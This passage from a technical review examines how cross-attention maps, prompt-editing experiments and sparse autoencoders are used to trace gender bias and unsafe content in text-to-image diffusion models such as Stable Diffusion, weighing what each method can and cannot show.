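Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between overlap and gender skew works out at about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few occupations. The images of journalists were almost perfectly gender-balanced, yet their overlap was among the highest. Mechanics were nearly all of one gender, and their overlap was no higher than chance.

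Chakraborty and colleagues take this mismatch to show that balanced outputs can conceal an association that persists inside the model. That is possible, but a more ordinary explanation is that gender is visible mainly in the face and the prompts asked for faces, so the map for the occupation word has few other regions to fall on. A model that drew men and women equally often in every occupation could still produce maps that both fall on the face. The overlap also has no direction, so it can't show whether a model draws every nurse as a woman or as a man.

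Some of the overlap may come from the text encoder. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024) showed in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* that tokens with similar text vectors tend to have similar cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion. They also derived this relation mathematically, under simplifying assumptions about the queries. If two keys are nearly the same, every query gives them nearly the same score, so the tokens have similar maps whatever the image shows.

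Chakraborty and colleagues tested their measure by comparing the map for "race" with the maps for eight other words, and found more overlap for words with similar text vectors. The overlap was 0.40 for "ethnicity" and 0.25 for "language". They took this as evidence that the measure captures meaningful associations. But Kim and colleagues' result predicts the same pattern for any pair of similar words, so the test can't distinguish a social bias in the image model from a similarity between two words.

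A further difficulty is that the overlap is largest in layers whose maps are a poor guide to what is in the picture. For the five occupations that Chakraborty and colleagues examined layer by layer, it was highest in the layers with 64-by-64 grids, at 0.42 to 0.48 on the way down the U-Net. In the 16-by-16 layers it was 0.15 to 0.19 on the way down, which is roughly chance, and 0.24 to 0.29 on the way back up. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues had found that the 16-by-16 maps locate objects best in the same model, scoring 71.5 on their simple images, while the 64-by-64 maps scored 40.2.

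Reducing the overlap is a better test of whether it matters. Chakraborty and colleagues adjusted the partly generated image at each step in the direction that separates the two masks. The gender overlap fell from 0.363 to 0.215, which removed about four fifths of the excess over chance, but the skew fell only from 0.59 to 0.48, or from roughly an 80/20 split to 74/26. The skew for race fell further, from 0.82 to 0.38, though the adjustment also changes the image in other ways, so the reduced overlap may not be the reason. Fair Diffusion, a method that varies the demographic terms in the prompt, cut the gender skew to 0.14 even though the overlap rose to 0.393. Counting a model's images by gender is therefore a more reliable way to tell whether it favours one gender than measuring overlap.

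### Locating nudity while the model draws it

Maps are better suited to locating things. In *Detect-and-Guide* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues used them to find nudity in images while Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still generating them, so that they could alter only the nude region. Their first attempt, with the words "nude person", failed because the map spread into the background and highlighted a cat.

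They therefore adjusted the tokens using Marcos-Manchón and colleagues' method. They trained on only eight generated images: five with nudity, each with a mask of the exposed body, and three harmless ones with empty masks. They left out the 64-by-64 layers, which they found too noisy. During generation, the adjusted tokens produce a new map at each step. The program treats any area with a value of at least 0.5 as detected nudity and steers the image away from nudity there, more strongly where the values are higher or the area is larger.

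Li and colleagues tested the system by generating four images for each of 931 prompts known to lead to sexual content, then counting exposed body parts with NudeNet, a separate detector. The count fell from 1,070 without protection to 86 with it, a 92 percent reduction. They also tested prompts from two attack methods designed to get around safeguards. The count fell by 78 percent, from 2,732 to 612, on 1,000 prompts from one method, and by 88 percent on 439 prompts from the other.

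These figures describe the whole system, not the detection rate of the maps. Li and colleagues show examples of the maps but don't score them against masks of new images. The steering method they built on achieved 86 percent without the maps. Restricting it to the detected regions raised that to 92 percent and kept harmless pictures closer to what the original model would have generated, lowering the FID between the two sets from 33.5 to 23.7. Some methods removed more nudity but had worse side effects. With SalUn, which retrains parts of the model, NudeNet detected no nudity, but the score for following ordinary prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.42. The map-based system scored 0.72.

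The system fails when a prompt triggers an unsafe image that the model has memorised. According to Li and colleagues, the image can then settle within the first five steps, before steering has much effect. They also adjusted tokens for blood, weapons and the cartoon dog Snoopy, and showed a few successful examples.

The adjusted token doesn't appear in the user's prompt, so it can detect nudity even when the prompt seems harmless, but it can't identify which word led to the nudity.

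### Whether a map shows a cause

All these methods use only the queries and keys and ignore the values, which carry what a token contributes. At the place on the nurse's face, "nurse" had a weight of 0.67 and "smiling" had 0.24. If the value vector for "smiling" is four times as long as the others, "smiling" contributes a vector of length 0.98 and "nurse" one of length 0.67, in units of the shorter vectors. "Nurse" has the higher weight in the map, but "smiling" changes the picture's state more at that place. Even a long contribution may have little effect on the final image, because contributions from different heads can cancel out and later layers may make little use of it.

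A cross-attention map shows only where information from a word enters the image, not where it moves afterwards. The U-Net's self-attention layers pass information between parts of the image, so something a word adds to the background at one layer can change the face at the next.

Comparing the maps of different words is just as hard. DAAM sets the cutoff for each word's mask at a fraction of that map's own maximum, so a word with tiny weights everywhere can get as prominent a mask as one that dominates the image. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) also observed in *Attend-and-Excite* that Stable Diffusion consistently gives high weight to the start token, which means nothing to the user. They discarded that token and rescaled the rest before reading the maps, which makes the remaining words look more influential than they were.

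Chefer and colleagues objected more directly that the maps are misleading and don't explain the image when Stable Diffusion leaves out one of the things in a prompt, which it often does. In their example, the model should have drawn a cat and a frog but drew only the cat. The map for "cat" fitted the cat, but the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture.

Other researchers describe these failures differently. *D-Fusion* (2025) reports that when a cat is missing from the picture, the map for "cat" has no clearly highlighted area. *Diffusion Probe* (2026), which predicts image quality from early maps, likewise reports that maps for badly rendered objects spread over irrelevant regions or shift from step to step. The accounts may be compatible, because a faint, scattered map can appear to have bright spots once a program scales it to its own maximum. Showing the original weights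 next to the scaled map would help reveal this.

A token's vector can also carry information from other words in the prompt, because the text encoder is a transformer whose layers pass information between tokens before the image model uses them. Chefer and colleagues note that in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the token "cat" receives information from "blue". A map for "cat" therefore shows where the network used a vector that may also include information about the cat's colour. If a prompt describes a nurse in a particular country or in a revealing dress, part of what "nurse" contributes to the image may come from those other words.

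In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors of one word or phrase, replaced all others with padding, and generated an image from what remained. Information had crossed over if the image showed something else from the prompt that did not appear when they encoded the word by itself. This happened in 10.65 percent of 15,950 pairs, mostly tested on a version of FLUX.1. The token "dog" from "a green dog" held no visible trace of green, whereas "pool" from "a pool by a table" produced a pool table.

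Mixing is thus less common than the encoder's design might suggest, and it is most likely to mislead when a word has several meanings. The 10.65 percent figure may be too low, because the test detected only information strong enough to show up in a picture, as judged by a model that agreed with human annotators in 81 percent of such cases. The test also covered only objects and properties named elsewhere in the prompt, so it would not have counted a link between "nurse" and women, which the encoder could have learned in training.

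Kaplan and colleagues found that one or two tokens usually carry the meaning of a whole word or phrase, which is another problem for reading maps token by token. For example, the encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. In words and phrases of several tokens, about half the tokens added nothing visible to the image, so a map for one of them may reveal little about the word.

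The maps still carry information. They locate objects far better than chance, and early maps help predict which objects the finished image will contain. There is also experimental evidence that attention affects what appears in the image. Chefer and colleagues adjusted the partly generated image until every subject in the prompt had a strong response somewhere in the maps, and missing subjects often appeared. In their survey, 65 people chose the adjusted images over those from three other methods, including unmodified Stable Diffusion, in 77 to 91 percent of answers, depending on the type of prompt. Consistent with this evidence, *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the maps as useful signs of how the prompt's influence is spread over the image, but not as accurate outlines of objects.

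Another approach is to build a network whose calculations directly give a relevance score for each token. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) describes such a model, in which words like "green", "hat" and "penguin" score higher than "a" and "with". This is sensible, but a method could separate meaningful words from filler and still misjudge which of two meaningful words mattered more. The approach also requires a specially built model, so it can't explain images from models already in use.

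A cross-attention map shows where a word acted on the image, which is usually the least puzzling part of a biased picture. The map for "nurse" would probably cover the face and the uniform whether the model had drawn a man or a woman, so it could confirm that the word acted on the face, but not that it made the face a woman's.

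## Changing the prompt and watching the image change

Changing the word "nurse" in a prompt and generating the image again from the same seed can show whether that word caused the face to be a woman's. Words are the easiest part of the process to test this way, but the results are harder to interpret than they look because the words in a prompt affect each other.

### Removing or replacing one word

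The test needs a score for each image, such as 1 if a classifier flags it as unsafe (or labels the person a woman) and 0 otherwise. Then

effect of a word = average over seeds of [score with the word − score without it]

In the nurse example, the effect is 0.45, because women appear in 95 of 100 pictures for "nurse" and 50 of 100 for "person". Using the same seeds for both prompts usually makes the estimate steadier, because each pair of pictures starts from the same noise.

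Deleting a word from the prompt moves every later token to a new position and can leave a phrase that makes no sense, such as "a photo of a". Replacing the word keeps the sentence intact, but its effect is then measured relative to the substitute word.

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) ran a replacement test on Stable Diffusion with prompts made of a nationality and the word "body". They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using the same seeds and settings throughout. A nudity detector flagged 35 percent of the images on average, but over 75 percent for Japan. Since only the nationality differed, it caused the gap. The association seems to come from the training data, where 90 percent of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22 percent across the 50 countries.

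Neither word in that prompt is objectionable, and the experiment doesn't measure the nationality's effect without "body" beside it. Tests that change one word at a time often don't answer this kind of question.

### Words that act together

Suppose a prompt contains two words, A and B, and that an investigator measures the unsafe rate with each, both or neither. Here are two invented cases, in percent:

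| Words present | Only the combination is unsafe | Either word is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 4 | 60 |
| B only | 4 | 60 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

In the first case, each word looks harmless when tested alone, adding only 2 points. Removing either one from the full prompt lowers the rate by 56 points, so each seems to account for nearly all of the harm. These two effects add up to 112 points, although the words together raise the rate by only 58, and neither removal shows that the harm depends on the pair. In the second case, removing just one word changes nothing, as with redundant features.

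Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total without double counting. They average a word's effect over every order in which one could add the words to the prompt. For two words,

value of A = ½ · [(A only − neither) + (both − B only)]

In the first case this is ½ · (2 + 56) = 29 points for A, and B also gets 29, for a total of 58. In the second case it is ½ · (58 + 0), which is also 29. The values are the same even though removing one word would solve the problem in the first case and do nothing in the second. A separate interaction term, both − A only − B only + neither, distinguishes the two cases. It is +54 when the effect requires both words and −58 when either word alone is enough.

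The cost grows quickly with the length of the prompt. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, each needing images from many seeds, so in practice one would have to sample the orders. Many of the subsets also aren't sensible phrases. (Researchers use the same formula to divide responsibility among groups of training images.)

Dewan, Zawar and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, measured interactions without generating a new picture for every subset. Their method takes one picture, adds noise to it, and has the model guess the noise with and without certain words. The more the words change the guess, the more information they carry about the picture:

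i(words; picture) = ½ ∫ average of ‖guess without the words − guess with the words‖² dα

Here α is the noise level, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, and the formula assumes that the model guesses as well as possible. The information that A and B carry together then splits into four parts:

i(A and B) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

Redundancy is information that both words supply, and synergy is information that only the combination supplies. To separate them, Dewan and colleagues also need to know how surprising each word is, h = −log(probability of the word), which they take from a language model called BERT. They define

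redundancy = min(h_A, h_B) − min(h_A − i_A, h_B − i_B)

where i_A and i_B are the amounts of information that A and B carry separately. Each word's unique part is its own information minus the redundancy, and synergy is whatever remains.

For example, suppose A carries 3 units of information, B carries 2, and the pair carries 9, with surprise values of 10 for A and 8 for B. The redundancy is 8 − 6 = 2, so A has a unique part of 1, B has 0, and the synergy is 6. Swapping the two surprise values changes the redundancy to 3, B's unique part to −1 and the synergy to 7. The image model is the same in both calculations, so part of the answer depends on BERT's estimate of how common the words are.

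The method gives sensible results in Dewan and colleagues' examples, which come from Stable Diffusion 2.1. In a prompt about someone swinging a baseball bat, "bat" had high synergy with "baseball" and much less with "He" or "swung". When the model drew the animal for "mole" in a prompt about a coworker, "mole" and "coworker" had low synergy.

They also checked some results by removing words. In a picture of a laptop and a mouse, "mouse" had high redundancy, and deleting it hardly changed the picture, while deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. But the DAAM map for "mouse" was bright, which would have led an investigator to expect a large effect. This is direct evidence that attention can mislead about causes, though it comes from a few selected pictures.

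Dewan and colleagues then paired 188 occupations with "male" and "female", and treated higher redundancy with one gender as a sign of bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" scored 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while "babysitter" scored 0.240 and 0.531. The averages were 0.286 for "male" and 0.194 for "female". The higher male average fits the output audits, but some of the gap could come from BERT, which may assign one gender word a lower probability than the other. The scores also can't replace a count of who appears in the images. The method currently handles only two phrases at a time, so it would miss a harm that appears only when three are combined.

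### Changing only the gender word

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) reports the largest test of how a single word affects the whole picture. The researchers built about 73,000 sets of three prompts that differed only in gender. For most sets, they took an image caption containing "person" or "people" and swapped in "woman" or "man", or the plurals. Another 811 sets described people at work, with "female" or "male" added before the profession. They ran the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, using the same starting noise for all three prompts in a set.

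They then measured whether the neutral version was closer to the feminine or the masculine one at three stages of the process. These are the results for one set of captions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The first number in each pair is the similarity to the feminine version and the second the similarity to the masculine one:

| Stage | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
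| Text vectors | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.980 / 0.982 |
| Compressed image after the last denoising step | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.755 / 0.782 |
| Finished image, compared by the vision model DINO | 0.543 / 0.576 | 0.545 / 0.581 | 0.527 / 0.566 |

The neutral prompt was closer to the masculine one at every stage, in all three models and for every source of prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text vectors and carries through to the image. The numbers fit this account but don't establish it. In version 2.0, which has a different text encoder, the gap between the text vectors is about a tenth of that in version 1.4, yet the gap between the finished images is slightly larger. Similarities from different encoders aren't on a common scale, so the smaller gap may still matter. But the image model could also have its own bias towards "man", separate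 from the one in the text vectors. To separate the two, somebody would have to retrain the image model with another text encoder.

Changing the gender word in the prompt altered much more than the person in the image. In version 1.4, when "person" was replaced with "woman", the program that compared the pictures marked 43 percent of the image as different, and 39 percent when it was replaced with "man". The changes affected the layout of the scene and objects that the prompt never mentioned.

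Wu and colleagues ran an object detector over the images and computed the share of each object's appearances that came from masculine prompts. A score of 0.5 means the object leaned toward neither gender. For version 2.0 and one set of captions, "baseball team" scored 0.91 and "golfer" 0.86, while "child" scored 0.31, "meal" 0.25 and "family" 0.11. Clothes had the most extreme scores, with bow ties at 1 and veils at 0. The objects in images from neutral prompts again resembled those from masculine prompts more than those from feminine prompts.

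Wu and colleagues sorted the objects by whether the prompt mentioned them and whether a DAAM map covered them. Objects that the prompt didn't mention differed significantly by gender in every dataset, but objects it did mention showed no significant difference in most datasets. The model seems to follow explicit instructions about equally for women and men, and to draw on gender associations when it fills in the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore advise users to name the objects they want, and to state a gender if they want a balanced set of people.

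With tens of thousands of prompts, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the scores for particular objects are more informative than the significance tests. The detector also makes errors, and when people checked 100 images, the noun it had missed most often was "woman". To check whether the result depended on the random starting noise, Wu and colleagues also used 1,000 seeds to generate images for the neutral, masculine and feminine versions of one caption, about a person watching falling balloons. The objects in the neutral images were more similar to those in the masculine images (0.773) than to those in the feminine ones (0.733).

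### Between the word and the image model

Changing a word in the prompt shows its effect on the image, but not what happens inside the text encoder. The encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output reaches the image model. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) instead passes the vectors from an earlier layer to the image model and generates a picture from them. Repeating this for successive layers gives a series of pictures that shows how the encoder's representation of the prompt develops.

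In the two systems they examined, familiar things appeared at earlier layers than rare ones, and scenes with several objects took more layers to form than simple ones. The same method could show at which layer the pictures for "a photo of a nurse" begin to favour women. However, the image model was not trained on vectors from earlier layers, so a poor picture may mean only that the model can't use them.

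Padding tokens complicate this further. The first versions of Stable Diffusion extend every prompt to 77 tokens, so "a photo of a nurse", which takes up seven with its start and end symbols, is followed by 70 padding tokens. Deleting "nurse" before encoding removes the word's influence, but wiping its vector after encoding doesn't if the encoder has copied information about the nurse into the padding.

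In *Padding Tone* (2025), Toker, Galil and colleagues tested whether padding affects the image. They replaced the vectors of either the real words or the padding with vectors from an empty prompt, then checked what the image still showed. The results differed by model. In some, the padding had picked up meaning during encoding, which happened when the developers had trained the text encoder for image generation instead of leaving it frozen. In some models that process text and image tokens together, the padding mattered only later, during denoising. Other models ignored it. An investigator who wants to blank out a word inside the pipeline therefore has to check first whether the model uses the padding.

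### Unsafe pictures from prompts without unsafe words

Schramowski and colleagues also built the best-known test of unsafe output, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images with 26 terms for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and collected the prompts users had written for the closest matches. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. A program that rates offensive language classed only 1.5 percent of them as toxic.

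Stable Diffusion 1.4 nevertheless produced inappropriate images 39 percent of the time, over ten images per prompt. The rate ranged from 34 percent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 percent for shocking images. The classifiers, Q16 for all kinds of content and NudeNet for nudity, also flagged about 9 percent of harmless images, by the researchers' estimate. If they missed no inappropriate images, the true rate would be about 33 percent.

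A prompt can ask for a disturbing picture and still get a low toxicity score, because the score measures rude or hateful language and a calm description of a wound contains none. Some I2P prompts clearly ask for disturbing pictures, while others mention nothing disturbing. The researchers chose the prompts based on the pictures those prompts had already produced, so the set is not a sample of ordinary use.

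These results are from 2022. More recent figures come mostly from papers that propose a safety method and run the unprotected model for comparison. These papers include *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026), *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026), *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026), *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) and *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, the developer of Qwen-Image.

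| Source | Unprotected model | What counted as unsafe | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All seven kinds, Q16 or NudeNet | 39% |
| *SafeDiffusion-R1* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All seven kinds, Q16 | 48.9% |
| Han and Lee (647 of the prompts) | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 | All seven kinds, NudeNet and an OpenAI classifier | 41%, 42%, 44% |
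| Konovalova and colleagues | FLUX.1 [schnell] | All seven kinds, Q16 | 40.6% |
| Ziv and Sharif | FLUX.1 [schnell] | Nudity, NudeNet | 4.3% |
| *InGuard* (pornography only) | Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-klein and three others | Pornography, a vision-language model | 3.2% to 16.5% |

The two rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 differ by ten points, so small differences between rows mean little. FLUX.1 [schnell] scores 40.6 percent when the test counts everything disturbing and 4.3 percent when it counts only nudity. On the broad measure, Stable Diffusion 3.0 and FLUX.1 show no sign of improvement over the 2022 model. The only figures for the newest models are for pornography, and these vary widely.

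Ziv and Sharif also generated five images per prompt, which helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of the random seed. For 11.3 percent of the prompts, at least one of the five images contained nudity. This figure would be 4.3 percent, the same as for single images, if the seed made no difference, and about 20 percent if every prompt carried the same risk. The actual figure is in between, so some prompts are riskier than others, but many of those produce nudity only with certain seeds.

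So it often makes little sense to blame a word for an unsafe picture. Schramowski and colleagues found no clear link between frequent words in the prompts and inappropriate images, and they warn that suppressing "bad" words isn't a reliable remedy. Removing one word may still make a particular picture safe. That means the picture depended on the word, along with the other words and the seed, but it doesn't mean the word is unsafe in other prompts.

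### Searching for wording that increases a bias

Removal tests start from a prompt that somebody already suspects. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, worked in the other direction and looked for neutral-sounding prompts that skew the output. A language model, told not to mention gender, writes a prompt piece by piece. For each possible continuation, a simple classifier reads the image model's activations and estimates whether the picture will show, say, a man. The search keeps the prompts with the highest value of

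log(probability of the text) + λ · log(average probability of a man over several seeds)

The first term keeps the text readable, and λ sets how strongly the search targets the bias. With the default settings, one prompt takes about 20,000 runs of the denoising network, or 2.4 minutes on a fast graphics processor.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts that the language model wrote without this guidance produced 69 percent men, and the search raised that share to 91 percent. When the search aimed for women instead, their share rose from 27 to 66 percent. On two versions that other researchers had modified to reduce bias, it raised the share of men from 59 to 76 percent and from 44 to 67 percent. A balanced result on a standard list of occupations therefore doesn't guarantee balance for more detailed prompts.

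Small additions could have large effects. In one example, 58 percent of the images for "artist" showed men. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79 percent, while adding "ethereally beautiful" gave 84 percent women. Some published prompts are less subtle, with one putting an engineer in a red dress and another mentioning a doctor's concern for "her" patient. Plitsis and colleagues filtered out prompts that reveal gender before computing the averages, which removed about one in six of the unmodified model's prompts at the stronger setting. A dress doesn't state gender, but drawing a woman because the prompt mentions one is a much more obvious bias than drawing a man because it mentions "focusing intently".

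The researchers also tried simply asking the language model for prompts that would subtly favour one gender. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this produced 85 percent men, close to the search's result, but only 46 percent women, compared with 66 percent for the search. The search also did better on SDXL for both genders. On FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which are transformers, the simpler method did better for both. For example, it produced 81 and 79 percent men, while the search's best results were 68 and 71 percent. The search used only one seed per candidate on those two models to save computation, which may have weakened its results.

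Plitsis and colleagues also looked for the words responsible by comparing the average share of men in images from prompts with and without each word. "Computer" and "thoughtful" were associated with men, and "garden" and "cozy" with women. This comparison is only correlational, because "computer" may appear mostly in prompts about engineers. Deleting "computer" from each prompt that contains it and regenerating the images with the same seeds would show how much of the skew depends on the word.

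## Finding sparse features that track harmful or biased content

If the word "nurse" leads to pictures of women, something inside the denoising network must link the word to the image. The network's neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's output, are hard to interpret because a single neuron rarely stands for a single thing. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's output as a combination of features that are often easier to name. In diffusion models, researchers have mostly used these features to find and remove objects, painting styles and nudity.

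### Why single neurons are hard to read

A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons instead of its own neuron. For example, an imaginary layer could represent three concepts with two neurons. A face adds (1, 0) to the neurons' values, a uniform adds (−0.5, 0.87) and a hospital bed adds (−0.5, −0.87). If the first neuron's value is −0.5, the picture could contain a uniform or a bed, and the second neuron's value is needed to tell which.

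Reading both neurons works as long as few concepts occur at the same place. If a uniform and a bed coincide, the values add up to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of a face. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons and can hold many more patterns, but they depend on the same condition. Pictures meet this condition because any one place shows only a few of the things the model can draw.

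### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these patterns. It assumes that each vector of activations x is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from examples:

z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

The encoder W_enc computes one number for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so z lists which features are active and how strongly. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their activations, to get x̂, an approximation of the original vector. The offset b is learned too.

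Training minimises

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · Loss_aux

The first term is the approximation error. The second helps train features that never enter the top k and so would otherwise never improve. Loss_aux measures how well these unused features could do the reconstruction, which gives them a training signal.

This loss has no term that rewards features for matching recognisable things. They often do anyway, because recurring parts of pictures are useful for rebuilding activations. But if one feature for the heads of both cats and dogs gives a lower loss than two separate features, training favours the shared one.

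Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained autoencoders of this kind on Stable Diffusion. Their dictionary has 20,480 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers, and k is 32, so each vector uses about one feature in 640. During training they applied this limit to a whole batch of vectors at once, which let detailed parts of a picture use more features than plain ones. The approximation missed 18 to 20 percent of the variation in the activations. When they later edited features, they added this missing part back unchanged to protect the picture, so the edits don't affect any information about a concept that the approximation missed.

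### What the autoencoder reads

One training sample is the activation vector at one place in the image at one denoising step. The layers Cywiński and Deja used have a 16 by 16 grid of places, so a fifty-step run gives 12,800 samples. The autoencoder receives neither the position nor the step number. After training, each feature has an activation at every place and step, and researchers can draw these activations as a map. Unlike a cross-attention map, this map isn't tied to a particular word, so a feature could in principle reveal a trait that isn't mentioned in the prompt.

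To decide where to attach the autoencoders, Cywiński and Deja disabled the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time and checked how the images changed. Disabling one block degraded objects the most, and disabling another almost erased the painting style, so they trained one autoencoder on each of these two blocks. The larger training job took 59 hours on a single graphics processor.

A feature in such a block might reflect only the prompt. To check this, Cywiński and Deja used activations from the half of classifier-free guidance in which the network runs without the prompt. A simple classifier could identify the object in the image from these activations, using only two features per kind of object. The features therefore also reflect the partly generated image. Randomly chosen features also did much better than chance, so a feature can carry information about a concept without being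 specific to it.

### Matching features to a concept

To find the features for a concept c, Cywiński and Deja collected activations from images with the concept and images without it. At each denoising step, every feature gets the score

score = μ(images with c) / Σμ(images with c) − μ(images without c) / Σμ(images without c)

Here μ is the feature's average activation and Σμ is the sum of these averages over all features. The score is the feature's share of the total activation on images with the concept minus its share on the other images. If the shares are 5 percent and 0.2 percent, the score is 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.048. If both shares are 5 percent, the score is zero, however active the feature is.

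Most features score close to zero, and even the best may score far below 0.048. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top feature for flowers in an autoencoder from SAeUron scored 0.0166, and many others had similar scores.

The score favours features that hold a large share of the activation over features that are specific to the concept. A feature that fires only for the concept but holds just 0.1 percent of the activation scores 0.001. The result also depends on the comparison images. To find what links nurses with women, one would compare pictures of female nurses with pictures of male nurses. If the comparison images showed sandwiches, features for uniforms would rank alongside features for women's faces. A high score is also only correlational evidence.

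### Suppressing the features

To get counterfactual evidence, Cywiński and Deja changed the selected features while the model was running. Wherever such a feature is more active than its average over the reference images, they replace its activation:

new activation = γ · (average activation on images with c) · (current activation)

The multiplier γ is negative. For example, if the average is 0.5, the current activation is 2 and γ is −5, the new activation is −5. The decoder then subtracts the feature's direction 2.5 times as strongly as it would have added it. This is a push in the opposite direction, although they call it blocking or ablation.

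The method was tested on UnlearnCanvas, the standard benchmark for concept erasure with sparse autoencoders. The benchmark covers 20 kinds of object and 50 painting styles. It includes classifiers that recognise these objects and styles, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the benchmark's images. The test prompts all follow the pattern "An image of Dogs in Cartoon style." A method scores well if the classifiers no longer recognise the target in the generated images but still recognise the other objects and styles.

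Suppressing a single feature at each step removed the target style from 95.8 percent of the images, while the classifiers still recognised other styles in 99.1 percent and objects in 99.4 percent. The removal rate for objects was 78.8 percent, but it varied widely. Dogs, frogs and sandwiches disappeared completely, but the classifier still recognised statues in 73 percent of the images and humans in 91 percent. The failure on humans matters most here, since most harmful or biased pictures show people.

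In one check, they varied γ and the number of suppressed features for cats, dogs and towers. With γ at zero, which switches the features off, the object remained recognisable in 91 to 99 percent of the images, even with 30 features off. The model could evidently draw the object without those features. The information could have survived in other features, in the part the autoencoder misses, or in later layers that read the prompt again. With 15 features and γ at −20, however, the object disappeared from 95 percent of the images. A negative γ can therefore remove an object even when the features' normal activity wasn't necessary for it, so a high removal rate doesn't show that the features caused the object to appear.

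The method also works less well for concepts outside the autoencoder's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on only half of the styles, they could remove those styles 99.8 percent of the time but the unseen ones only 51 percent. An autoencoder may therefore lack a good feature for a harm that its training prompts didn't include.

### Attaching the autoencoder elsewhere

SDXL Turbo is a Stable Diffusion model distilled to make a picture in a single denoising step. Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several of its blocks, and Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses them to search for features that match a named concept. These autoencoders encode a block's output minus its input, which is what the block adds to the picture. If a feature for women's faces is active, the block itself is contributing that trait rather than just passing it along.

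With only one step, each feature has one activation at each position, so an investigator doesn't have to work out which of fifty steps mattered. But a single step can't show how a trait develops during denoising. The distilled model may also use different features from the original model.

Baker changed the matching score to count only the part of each image that contains the object. A segmentation program outlines the object, and the score compares the outlined regions with those of other objects. Without this change, a feature for grass could rank highly for horses, because horses often stand on grass. The same precaution would make sense for people, because Wu and colleagues found that changing only the gender word also changed the clothes and surroundings in generated images.

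It isn't clear that features from SDXL Turbo are as useful for removing things. In a small test by Cassano and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder removed the target object from 13.9 percent of the images and left the other objects recognisable in 85.6 percent. These average 49.7, slightly below the 50 an unmodified model would score. The benchmark's classifiers were poorly suited to this test because they were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. Baker had to retrain them on SDXL Turbo's images because the originals were poor at distinguishing the styles.

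An autoencoder can also be applied to the prompt, before any image is generated. According to Cassano and colleagues, a method called Concept Steerers trains an autoencoder on the text encoder's vectors and uses it to look for directions that match a concept. They object that changing the text alone may fail when an attack exploits the deeper layers.

Text features help with tracing because they come before the image model, so they can separate the encoder's contribution from the image model's. If a feature for women is active in the vector for "nurse", the encoder has supplied at least part of the association. If the feature appears only in the U-Net, the image model is the more likely source, though the text autoencoder might lack a suitable feature. Text features can't show where a trait appears in the picture or whether the image model uses it.

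### Features that are split or shared

A single concept can be spread over many features, which researchers call feature splitting. Someone who examines only the top feature will then miss most of the concept. A single feature can also respond to several concepts, so it may look like evidence of harmful content when it is responding to something harmless.

SAeUron's results for animals show that suppressing one concept can severely damage others that share its features. When Cywiński and Deja suppressed the features for cats, the classifier no longer recognised any dogs and recognised only 3 percent of the rabbits. When they suppressed the features for rabbits, it recognised no cats. The average for retained objects was still 95.5 percent, because most objects, such as cats and waterfalls, have little in common. They traced part of the problem to one feature that their score had selected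 for both cats and dogs during the first ten denoising steps, and whose map covered the heads of both animals. Such failures are harder to inspect with methods that retrain the whole model.

Cassano and colleagues tried to prevent splitting by adding labels to the training. Their method, SAEmnesia, starts from an ordinary autoencoder and assigns each concept the feature with the highest score for it. It then continues training with an extra loss for samples whose prompt names the concept:

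concept loss = −log σ(v)

Here v is the assigned feature's value before TopK, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 at v = 0 and 0.05 at v = 3, so training makes the feature fire strongly whenever its concept is named. Other terms in the loss keep most features inactive and discourage object and style features from firing together.

For flowers, the top feature's score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and it now stood out clearly from the rest. With one feature per concept, only the multiplier is left to tune, so Cassano and colleagues needed 7 trial runs per concept instead of 210.

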